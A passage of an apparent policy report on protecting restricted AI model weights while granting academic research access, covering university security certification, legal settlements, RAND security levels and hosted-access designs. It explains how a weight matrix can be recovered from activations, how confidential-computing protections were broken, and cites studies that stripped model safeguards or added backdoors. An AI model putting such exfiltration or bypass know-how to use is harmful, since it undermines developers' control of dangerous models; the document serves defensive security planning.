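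The review drew over 1,100 responses, and more than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the department's task force outlined short- and medium-term changes in late October. Outside certification was still on hold at the November hearing. As of early December 2026, a university can therefore hold a new Pentagon contract without any outsider having assessed its systems.

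A developer can require an outside assessment in its own licence regardless of the Pentagon's timetable, and firms still exist to carry one out. One of them, Redspin, surveyed defence contractors in the summer of 2026 and found that 78.2% were still working towards certification or already had it at Level 2, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Redspin sells assessments, so it has an interest in that result, but the market evidently has not collapsed.

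### Which universities hold a certificate

At least three universities have passed an outside assessment at Level 2:

| University | Enclave | Design | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan State | Regulated Research Enclave | Cloud, separate from the campus network | Certified in April 2026 |
| Purdue | PHASR | On-site computing combined with cloud | Certified in July 2026 |
| Georgia Tech | Shield | Secure research enclave | Project launched in 2025 |

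All three met all 110 requirements. Georgia Tech reports the highest possible score, also 110, in the Defense Department's supplier system. These results show that a university can meet an outsider's demanding security requirements, but they don't measure how often intruders get into such enclaves.

Each certificate also covers a particular system, not the whole university. If the lab keeps the weights on an ordinary cluster outside that system, the developer can't use the certificate to judge whether they are secure.

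Other universities are further behind. The University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee had reached Level 1 and was building an enclave, aiming to reach Level 2 in November 2026. Utah State University's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) at USU* says the university is working on Level 1 and refers more sensitive projects to its research security office, which looks for an enclave or an outside partner.

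A university without a security certificate may still have good security. Stanford University's *Research Cybersecurity and Data Security Resources* explains that most of the university's research is exempt from CMMC because it is fundamental research, which scientists are free to publish. But many AI safety researchers work in computer science departments that do this kind of research, so the researchers who most want the weights may be at universities that never had a reason to get certified.

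### University-run defence laboratories

Some universities also run laboratories that hold government secrets. Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory each employ thousands of people, and Penn State and Georgia Tech have large defence laboratories too. These laboratories operate much more like defence contractors than like the hypothetical lab.

Most of the staff at these enclaves are permanent professional employees. Anyone who works with classified material needs a security clearance, which requires a government background investigation and, generally, US citizenship. The material stays in approved rooms and on approved computers that are not connected to the internet, and government inspectors visit. Students may work there, but few can count on building a thesis around results they might not be allowed to publish.

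A laboratory like this could probably meet much of SL3, and its guards, isolated networks and vetting resemble parts of SL4. This judgement is based on the general rules for classified work, since nobody has published an assessment of such a laboratory against RAND's levels. The laboratory would still have to apply those protections to the weights. The US government can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a developer cannot have its own model classified simply on request. It would need a government sponsor, or a contract in which the laboratory agrees to treat the weights as if they were classified.

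Clearances do not stop every insider. In the 1990s, the scientist Wen Ho Lee copied weapons design codes to portable tapes at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory that the University of California then ran. He had passed more checks than almost any doctoral student, and the lab's computers did not prevent the copying. He pleaded guilty in 2000 to one count of mishandling national defence information, and prosecutors dropped the other 58 counts. They never showed that he had given the codes to anyone, but investigators never found some of the tapes.

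Defence laboratories are a reasonable place for government-backed tests of very dangerous models. They can't replace a vetted-access tier for ordinary academics, because most of the students and many of the professors who would apply could not get into these labs. A university's experience keeping secrets in one building is also weak evidence that it can keep them in its other labs, as the legal cases below suggest.

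### What inspectors found

The best independent check on academic defence contractors is several years old. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Protection of Military Research Information and Technologies* (2022) examined whether 10 contractors protected controlled unclassified information from insiders and outside attackers. MeriTalk reports that four did not enforce multi-factor login or strong passwords. Three were slow to identify and fix weaknesses in their networks and systems.

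All 10 contractors handled military research, and at least some had been contractually required to follow the security standard SP 800-171 for years. The Inspector General recommended that officials make one contractor enforce multi-factor login, close inactive accounts and protect information on removable media. These are some of the most basic measures in the standard, and each matters for protecting a model that fits on a memory stick.

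The audit is weaker evidence about universities than some coverage implied. In Federal News Network's *University researchers don't do a good job of protecting military information*, Gregory Crawford, who managed the audit, says the sample included universities, non-profit institutes and companies. The four contractors with weak logins might include several universities or only one, and ten organisations are too few to give a reliable rate. The Inspector General's office did find enough of the same problems elsewhere to publish a special report in 2023 on common weaknesses among defence contractors.

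### What the Justice Department alleged

The False Claims Act lets the US government sue anyone who knowingly makes false claims for federal money. A private person who knows about the fraud can start the case and receive a share of what the government recovers. The Justice Department has used the act against two universities over cybersecurity promises. Both settled, and no court decided whether the allegations were true.

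In October 2024, Penn State agreed to pay $1.25 million to settle government allegations that between 2018 and 2023 it had failed to put required controls in place under 15 contracts or subcontracts with the Defense Department or NASA. According to the Department of Justice's *The Pennsylvania State University Agrees to Pay $1.25M*, the university alledgedly disclosed in its scores that some controls were missing, but misrepresented when it would introduce them and did not pursue its plans for doing so. It also allegedly used a cloud provider that did not meet the Pentagon's requirements. Penn State said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing.

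The former chief information officer of Penn State's Applied Research Laboratory brought the case and received $250,000. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2024) noted that the agreement did not mention restitution, and suggested that the government may have struggled to prove damages because there had been no breach. The allegations, if accurate, are a warning about NIH's practice of accepting a plan with completion dates in place of finished work.

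Georgia Tech's case concerned one lab, Astrolavos, which did cyber-defence research for the Pentagon. The government alleged that until December 2021 the lab either had no anti-virus software on its computers and networks or did not run or update it. The Department of Justice's *United States Files Suit Against the Georgia Institute of Technology* says the university allegedly accepted this to satisfy the professor who led the lab. The lab also allegedly had no system security plan until at least February 2020.

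The most serious allegation concerned the score of 98 out of 110 that Georgia Tech had reported for its whole campus. The Department of Justice's *Georgia Tech Research Corporation Agrees to Pay $875,000* says the government considered the score false because the university had no campus-wide system to assess and had based the score on a "fictitious" environment. Two former members of the university's cybersecurity team started the case and received $201,250.

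Georgia Tech disputed the allegations, saying that no data had leaked and that the government had told it the research needed no cybersecurity restrictions. Report on Research Compliance's *GA Tech ‘Worked Hard to Educate’ DOJ* (2025) describes the payment as surprisingly small. That might mean the case was weak, or only that both sides wanted to avoid a trial. The university's later success with Shield is much better evidence about Shield than the lawsuit is, though it does not show what happened in the lab.

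Companies also have problems with self-assessment. In a more recent case, the Justice Department announced a $13 million settlement with ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace on 3 November 2026 over alleged failures between 2018 and 2024. The Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) lists missing security plans, incomplete controls and an unsuitable cloud provider among the alleged failures. The government did not identify a break-in.

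Former university staff brought both academic cases, which suggests that outsiders have difficulty spotting a bad self-assessment. An AI developer would have even less protection than the Pentagon, because the False Claims Act covers federal money. A university that made a false promise to a private developer would normally face only a contract dispute. The developer should therefore ask for the assessor's report before sending the weights.

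### Do conflicting rules waste money?

University associations say that much of what universities spend on compliance does little for security. In *Harmonizing Federal Cybersecurity Compliance for Research Data*, CASC complains that agencies use different standards or different versions of the same one. For example, CMMC uses revision 2 of SP 800-171, while NIH wants universities to move to revision 3. Other contracts refer to SP 800-53 or add their own requirements. As a result, according to CASC, some universities run separate environments for health data, NIH data and defence contracts, with duplicate equipment and assessments.

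*EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) summarises a similar complaint from EDUCAUSE, the main US association for university IT. EDUCAUSE told the Pentagon that managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves. Universities have to maintain plans, overlapping policies and evidence for auditors, and EDUCAUSE would rather they spent the money on reducing risk. It also asked for a legal safe harbour for organisations that make a documented, good-faith effort to comply, because greater reliance on self-assessment increases the risk of lawsuits.

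An outsider cannot check a system that nobody has documented. If the Georgia Tech allegations were true, the missing plan and the missing anti-virus software were parts of the same problem. Arrington (2026), in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, also argues against loosening the standard now. She is a former Defense Department chief information officer who helped create CMMC, so she has a stake in its success. But Mitch and colleagues likewise found that security regimes work less well without a way to verify compliance.

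The associations are right about duplication, since two enclaves with the same staff are probably less secure than one because somebody has to update both. Their case against paperwork is weaker for dangerous weights, where an undetected security gap could do irreversible harm. CASC itself wants outside audits for high-risk projects and self-attestation for the rest. It also asks for shared regional centres for small and large universities. Universities could reasonably object if every AI company wrote its own security questionnaire. A developer could instead follow CASC's advice by accepting an existing SP 800-171 assessment and adding only the few measures that weights need.

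### An ordinary lab and an enclave against RAND's levels

The table compares an ordinary lab and an enclave that complies with SP 800-171 against RAND's benchmarks for three security levels. (E) marks a cell based on evidence (a survey, a published standard or a description of a real system), and (J) marks a judgement about what is typical. The last three columns summarise RAND's benchmarks, which are expert opinion.

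| Control | Ordinary lab | Compliant enclave | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location of weights | Laptops, workstation and cluster (J) | Only systems inside the boundary (E) | Servers only | A few central locations | Physically separate systems |
| Copying the file | Anyone in the lab (J) | Approved users, inside the enclave (E) | Relevant employees | At most 20 people | At most 20, and no third parties |
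| Login | Second factor in use somewhere at 98% of British universities (E) | Second factor for network logins (E) | Hardware security keys | As SL2 | As SL2 |
| Outgoing data | Mostly unrestricted (J) | Approved connections, no cap on volume (E) | No cap | For example, under 1% of the weights a year | Hardware limit, for example 5% a year |
| Other work on the machines | Any user's jobs (J) | Often other restricted projects (J) | Allowed | Nothing less secure | As SL3, on audited hardware |
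| Physical access | Locked office or shared room (J) | Escorted visitors and a log of entries (E) | Guarded data centre | Two barriers and frequent sweeps | Guards on every route, no phones |
| Insiders | Normal hiring and admission checks (J) | Screening before access (E) | Training and mock phishing | Extensive screening every six months | Monitoring like that of nuclear weapons staff |
| Outside testing | Rarely aimed at one lab (J) | Outside assessment at some universities (E) | Accredited firm tries to break in | Elite team with code and passwords | Team with foreign intelligence experience |

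The evidence for the enclave column comes mostly from what the standard requires and what universities say they have built. An enclave that exists only in a security plan belongs in the first column. The judgements about ordinary labs are also rough, since a careful group may already keep its files on one server.

On this comparison, a compliant enclave comes close to SL2. It may still lack hardware keys, and a CMMC Level 2 assessment does not include an attempt to break in. Fixing both gaps is inexpensive by university standards.

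An ordinary enclave falls much further short of SL3, mainly because researchers can read and copy the weights. The enclave's staff could run the trillion-parameter model on reserved machines with a limit on outbound data, or the biology model on the isolated workstation. To reach SL3, either arrangement would also need regular screening and an outside team that tries to steal the weights.

No university has published evidence that its enclave meets SL3. A well-funded university could plausibly meet most of SL3's requirements for a handful of researchers if the developer or a funder helped pay for the testing. An ordinary campus enclave cannot meet SL4.

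## Research access without handing over the weights

An ordinary campus enclave falls short of SL3 mainly because researchers can read and copy the weights. The developer can prevent this by keeping the weights somewhere it trusts and having researchers work on them there. The table compares four ways to do this.

| Arrangement | Where the weights sit | What the researcher can do | Who would probably pay | In use today |
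|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote interface | Servers of the developer or a separate host | Send experiments and receive results | Host or research funder | Yes for open models, partly for closed ones |
| Trusted research environment | A host's closed system | Run their own code and take out checked results | Public funder, with user fees | Yes for health data |
| Supervised room | A guarded site | Almost anything, on site | Developer or government | Yes for confidential statistics and source code |
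| Confidential computing | Encrypted, possibly on campus | Run programs the developer has approved | University or host | The hardware is on sale, but has known weaknesses |

### Remote interfaces that expose the internals

The best working example of a research interface is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), run from Northeastern University in Boston. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. A researcher writes an experiment in ordinary PyTorch code on a laptop, using a library called NNsight. The library records the operations and the points in the model where they apply, without running them, and sends this record to NDIF, which already has the model loaded. NDIF runs the model, carries out the operations at those points and returns the values the researcher asked to save.

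In the paper's example, a researcher sets three neurons in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to a fixed value, and the model produces "lie" instead of "truth". NNsight can also collect gradients, change weights and run training loops. These changes don't alter the shared model, so many people can use it at once.

NDIF is free for researchers who have a US affiliation or a US collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. The National Science Foundation funded it with a $9 million award (NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*). The largest model listed in NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* has 405 billion parameters. All the models are open, so NDIF has no reason to stop anyone copying them. Fiotto-Kaufman and co-authors think closed developers could adopt the same design, and encourage them to do so.

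A developer with restricted weights would have to change the design first. NDIF lets users work on a copy of the parameters, which protects other people's experiments but does not keep the numbers secret. Blocking requests to read the weights would not be enough either. Much of a language model consists of matrices, which are grids of weights. A matrix W turns a list of input numbers x into a list of outputs y:

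y = Wx

A researcher who can set x and read y can recover W. Setting the first input to 1 and the others to 0 gives the first column of W as the output. Repeating this for each input gives the whole matrix, even though the researcher has asked only for activations.

An egress limit still works against this trick for a large model, because the activations take up about as much space as the weights they reveal. But legitimate research can also produce a lot of data. The 405-billion-parameter Llama model has 126 layers, each of which produces 16,384 numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). At two bytes per number, that is about 4.1 megabytes per token. RAND's example allowance of 1 gigabyte a month would cover 242 tokens, or roughly 180 words.

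Researchers would therefore have to do most of their analysis on the server. To find out whether a model represents some fact about a toxin, they can train a small classifier on the activations there and take out only the classifier, which might be 33 kilobytes. NDIF already encourages this because it is faster. For the 2-gigabyte biology model, any limit small enough to protect the weights would be too small to be useful, so the host would have to offer a fixed list of functions and test each one for leaks.

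Charnock and colleagues report that developers of closed models have let some outsiders fine-tune models on their own data, adjust how the model selects words, and see the probabilities it assigns to them. Even those probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions. The team considers this middle level of access feasible for companies now, but found that as of January 2026 no outside evaluator had tried white-box access to a closed model.

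Its three access levels also cover how much information and time evaluators get. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Either would be far too short for a doctoral project. A research service would have to keep the same version of a model running for several years, partly so that other groups could repeat the experiments.

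### Trusted research environments for data and models

In a trusted research environment, researchers bring their code to the protected material, and staff or software check the results before they leave. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes such environments for the most dangerous new biological data, which it sorts into five biosecurity data levels (BDLs):

| Level | Data | Main controls |
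|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Almost all biological data | None required |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms | Managed access, logs, limits on download rates |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity, hardware keys, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion, in virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, trusted research environment |
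| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural ones | Advance screening, trusted research environment with facial recognition |

These levels depend on the assumption that a model needs data about a trait to become good at predicting or designing it. The paper acknowledges that some models can already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do. If that proves common, the levels would need revising, because BDL-1 data could produce a model with BDL-4 abilities. The scheme also leaves out existing data, which anyone may already have downloaded.

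Health researchers have for years studied patient records in trusted research environments such as OpenSAFELY in England, the SAIL Databank in Wales and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States. None of these shows that the approach works for training large AI models, which needs far more computing power. The paper describes such environments as expensive to run and recommends that Congress fund a shared platform that small labs could use for a fee.

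Protecting a model differs from protecting patient records in several ways, including that the results are harder to check. Someone checking results from health data can reject a table that describes too few patients, but a biology model might produce a genetic sequence that is itself dangerous. Such a sequence can be a very small file, since a coronavirus genome of about 30,000 letters fits in 7.5 kilobytes. The paper suggests screening outputs for dangerous sequences, but a newly designed sequence may not closely resemble anything on a list of known pathogens.

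Unlike averaging patient data, training a dangerous model further does not make it safer, so a host that let researchers export fine-tuned versions would repeat UK Biobank's mistake. A ban on exporting weights would do little harm to most projects, because they need test scores and graphs far more often than a copy of the model.

Checking the outputs of a small vetted tier should be manageable. If 20 labs each exported ten files a week and each file took 15 minutes to check, the work would take 50 hours a week, a little more than one full-time job. The checkers would need to understand both biology and machine learning, so they would be expensive to hire.

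### Supervised rooms

Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish argue in an opinion piece that outside auditors should study models in rooms like those intelligence agencies use for secret documents. Visitors hand over their phones at the door. The room blocks sound and radio signals, guards protect it, and staff regularly search it for hidden devices. Auditors can work freely with the full weights inside the room.

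This is the isolated workstation described earlier, except that the developer or a national facility would run it. That would better protect the small biology model, because professional guards, rather than lab members, would enforce the ban on memory sticks. Visitors almost certainly couldn't memorize a billion weights, though they could remember what they learned about the developer's methods, and a corrupt guard could let a device through.

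Volkov and his co-authors also suggest a milder version, in which researchers use laptops that have no working ports and connect only to the developer's system. The laptops would be more convenient, but anyone could film the screen at home, which matters for a small model.

They expect the rooms to be cost-effective if placed in universities and AI hubs, but leave the cost analysis for later. They also leave open whether working in one would cut a researcher's productivity by 20% or by a factor of ten. For the hypothetical lab, a lot would depend on distance, because a student could spend two afternoons a week in a room across campus, but few students could move to another city for a year.

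Similar rooms exist for other sensitive material. The US Census Bureau has long run secure rooms, many of them at universities, where approved researchers analyse confidential records and staff review the results before release. The Chinese telecoms company Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, England, where security-cleared staff examined its products, including their source code, for the British government. The board overseeing the work, chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, reported publicly in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment. A company can evidently fund such a centre without controlling its findings, provided someone else supervises the work.

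A national laboratory could also provide the computers. ALCF, the supercomputing facility at Argonne National Laboratory, already runs a service that hosts AI models for scientists. Hosting restricted weights would require much stricter security, but the staff would have experience running large models for outside users.

### Encrypted weights on verified hardware

Confidential computing might let a university store the weights without being able to read them. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form. The university's processor has a protected area that other software, including the operating system, cannot read. The chip produces a signed statement, called an attestation, of which program is running there. The developer checks the attestation and then releases the key that decrypts the weights inside the protected area.

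If this worked perfectly, it would solve one of the worst problems with shared clusters, because an intruder with administrator rights could no longer copy the weights from memory. But researchers have repeatedly broken the protection. In 2025, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham described Battering RAM, a $50 circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory and defeats both Intel's and AMD's protections. Later that year, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, which attacks newer memory using equipment that cost less than $1,000. They extracted the keys that sign attestations and used them to undermine Nvidia's protection for graphics processors. A developer that trusted a forged attestation would send its decryption key to an unprotected machine.

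Both attacks require physical access to the computer, but a student with a screwdriver and some skill in electronics could carry them out. Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to stop such attacks. That may be acceptable in a guarded data centre, but on a campus the people who can open the server are the ones the developer is trying to keep from copying the weights.

Even unbreakable hardware would not protect the weights from a program running inside it. If researchers may run any code there, that code can write the weights to an ordinary file. The developer would have to approve each program or limit its output, just as with a remote interface.

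*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* adds that few academics have access to confidential computing hardware, and that nobody has yet worked out how to use it to keep data hidden throughout a research project, which may prove impossible. For now, confidential computing is a useful extra layer of security at a guarded host, but it doesn't justify sending dangerous weights to a campus.

### How the RUSI framework rates access

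Hurel and colleagues offer the most systematic public comparison of the risks of different kinds of access. They heard from 39 people, including evaluators, security specialists and staff of AI companies, in three online workshops between October and December 2025 and in individual consultations. Google supported the project financially. It also decides who may examine its own models, so it has an interest in how people describe the risks, though this doesn't invalidate the findings.

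The framework has seven categories of security risk:

- **Model theft:** someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's outputs.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one.
- **Model manipulation:** someone alters the model, for example by adding a hidden backdoor.
- **Jailbreak or safety bypass:** someone gets round the safeguards without changing the model.
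- **Accidental exposure:** someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
- **Credential compromise:** someone steals an evaluator's login.
- **Access persistence:** an evaluator's access continues after it should have ended.

The framework's matrix also includes weaponisation, meaning the use of the model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome. It rates each kind of access as a high, medium or low risk in each category. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access. These are the ratings for querying a model and for reading or changing its internals:

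| Risk | Querying the model | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | Not rated |
| Model manipulation | Not rated | Not rated | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
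| Access persistence | Medium | Not rated | High |

Hurel's group concludes that changing a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access overall. That makes sense if evaluators work on the model the public uses, because a backdoor would affect everyone who uses it. The risk is much lower if each researcher changes a private copy that the host later deletes. The group's risk ratings are indicative expert judgements, which it expects to revise as evidence accumulates.

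The matrix has a more serious gap for a developer choosing between a download and a hosted service. It puts reading activations and reading weights in the same column, although a researcher who sees a few activations through a capped interface gets far less than a copy of the weights. The high theft rating therefore applies fully to a download but probably overstates the risk of a well-designed interface.

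The framework also classes the LLaMA leak as accidental exposure, although someone posted the files deliberately. It lists states and competitors as the main actors behind model theft. A university's list should also include authorised users who want to make the model public.

The framework covers only closed frontier models, not open models or those with narrow applications, so it does not directly apply to the small pathogen model. Many of its proposed controls would still suit such a model, including environments that block exports, logins that expire automatically, and a security assessment of the evaluator before access begins.

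### Does hosted access rule out important research?

Critics of hosted access object that researchers can ask only the questions the interface allows. The table lists several published studies that relied on having the weights, with a judgement of whether a hosted service could have supported each one. Nobody has tested these judgements by repeating the studies on a hosted service.

| Study | What the researchers did | Could a hosted service have supported it? |
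|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 and human viruses | Fine-tuned the model on 110 viruses and scored its predictions | Yes, if the host accepted the virus data |
| Removal of safeguards from Llama 2 | Fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model to answer harmful requests | Yes, if the host allowed harmful training data |
| Tests of weight locking | Rewrote the weights in another mathematical form to undo the lock | Only with a private copy and freedom to change it |
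| *Deep Ignorance* | Trained models on filtered data, then tampered with them | The tampering, yes; the training needed a cluster of their own |

The Evo 2 study is the most encouraging case. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, which shares several authors with it, reports that fine-tuning also improved the model's predictions of viral sequences it had not seen. The researchers could have published their results without taking the weights out of the host's system. But they would have needed a host that let them train on the data the developer had left out, and a commercial fine-tuning service would probably refuse to allow that.

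Weight locking is the hardest case to study without handing over the weights. With only a fixed menu of functions, the researchers would have missed the weakness, because the menu's designer would not have thought to include the attack that worked. They would have needed a trusted research environment or a supervised room where they could run any code on their own copy. A few other studies, such as a test of how quickly an amateur could get a stolen model running at home, would be difficult anywhere but on the researchers' own machines. An open model of similar design is usually a reasonable substitute in those studies.

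Hosting would, though, let many labs study a wider range of questions. Fiotto-Kaufman's team examined 184 papers on how models work inside. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied only models that scored below 40% on a widely used multiple-choice test, on which guessing gives 25%. Much better open models were available, but they were hard to run. In the team's own tests, NDIF was faster than loading the model on a separate machine for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

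### Who sees the research and who can stop it

A developer that hosts a lab's experiments can read them. If it learns that the lab is about to show that the developer's safeguards fail, it might end the lab's access or publish its own account first. Researchers who expect this may avoid questions that could embarrass the developer. The developer could also unintentionally disrupt research by replacing the model halfway through a student's thesis.

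Handing over the weights gives researchers much more independence, because the developer cannot watch each experiment after the download. But the developer still decides who gets the weights, and a licence can let it demand them back. Without that oversight of experiments, misuse can also go unseen, so the lab should log the questions it puts to the model even when it holds the weights.

The best solution is for someone other than the developer to host the model. A university consortium or national laboratory could hold the weights and keep the logs, which the developer would see only after a security incident. NDIF comes close to this, although it relies on the model's provider to approve each user. The contract should also let the host end a project only for a security breach, guarantee the same model version throughout, and leave researchers free to publish.

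Applicants need protection from a public host too. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* notes that NIH's data committees can take months to decide, that scientists have complained of arbitrary refusals, and that appeals are difficult or impossible. It recommends guaranteed deadlines and an appeal to a neutral body, both of which a model host could adopt.

The developer would still have a fair claim to learn of some findings early. Hurel and colleagues recommend that evaluators report dangerous capabilities to the developer within an agreed number of hours, and that contracts protect good-faith research from legal action. Early reporting lets the developer fix a serious flaw before criminals hear of it. Without the legal protection, a developer could use the early warning to threaten the researchers who found the flaw.

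### One large target

A host that holds many dangerous models would attract more skilled attackers than any single lab, and one successful break-in could expose all the models. The intrusion at Fugaku shows that a large national facility can lose control of its administrator keys. A research service also has to accept programs from outsiders, which gives attackers a way in that a disconnected workstation lacks.

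Giving each university its own copy replaces one large target with many smaller ones. In the earlier example, 20 universities each had a 2% annual chance of losing the weights, which made a 33% chance that at least one would. A single host would be riskier only if it were more than 16 times as likely to lose the weights as one of those universities. A specialised host with a full-time security team should do much better than that, even against stronger attackers. If the developer is the host, research access adds no stored copy of the weights, though the researchers' interface still needs protection.

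The host can also limit how much a thief gets from one break-in. It can keep each model on its own machines with its own keys, and remove models from the service when nobody is studying them. NDIF users send a list of mathematical operations instead of arbitrary programs, so a host using NDIF's design could reject any operation it had not checked. This would exclude some experiments, but researchers could run those in a supervised room.

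Universities that train dangerous models themselves could use the same host. The lab would deposit the weights, and the host would vet applicants and run their experiments instead of the lab. The lab would also have to delete its own copies, including the versions saved during training, or the campus would remain the easier place to steal the model.
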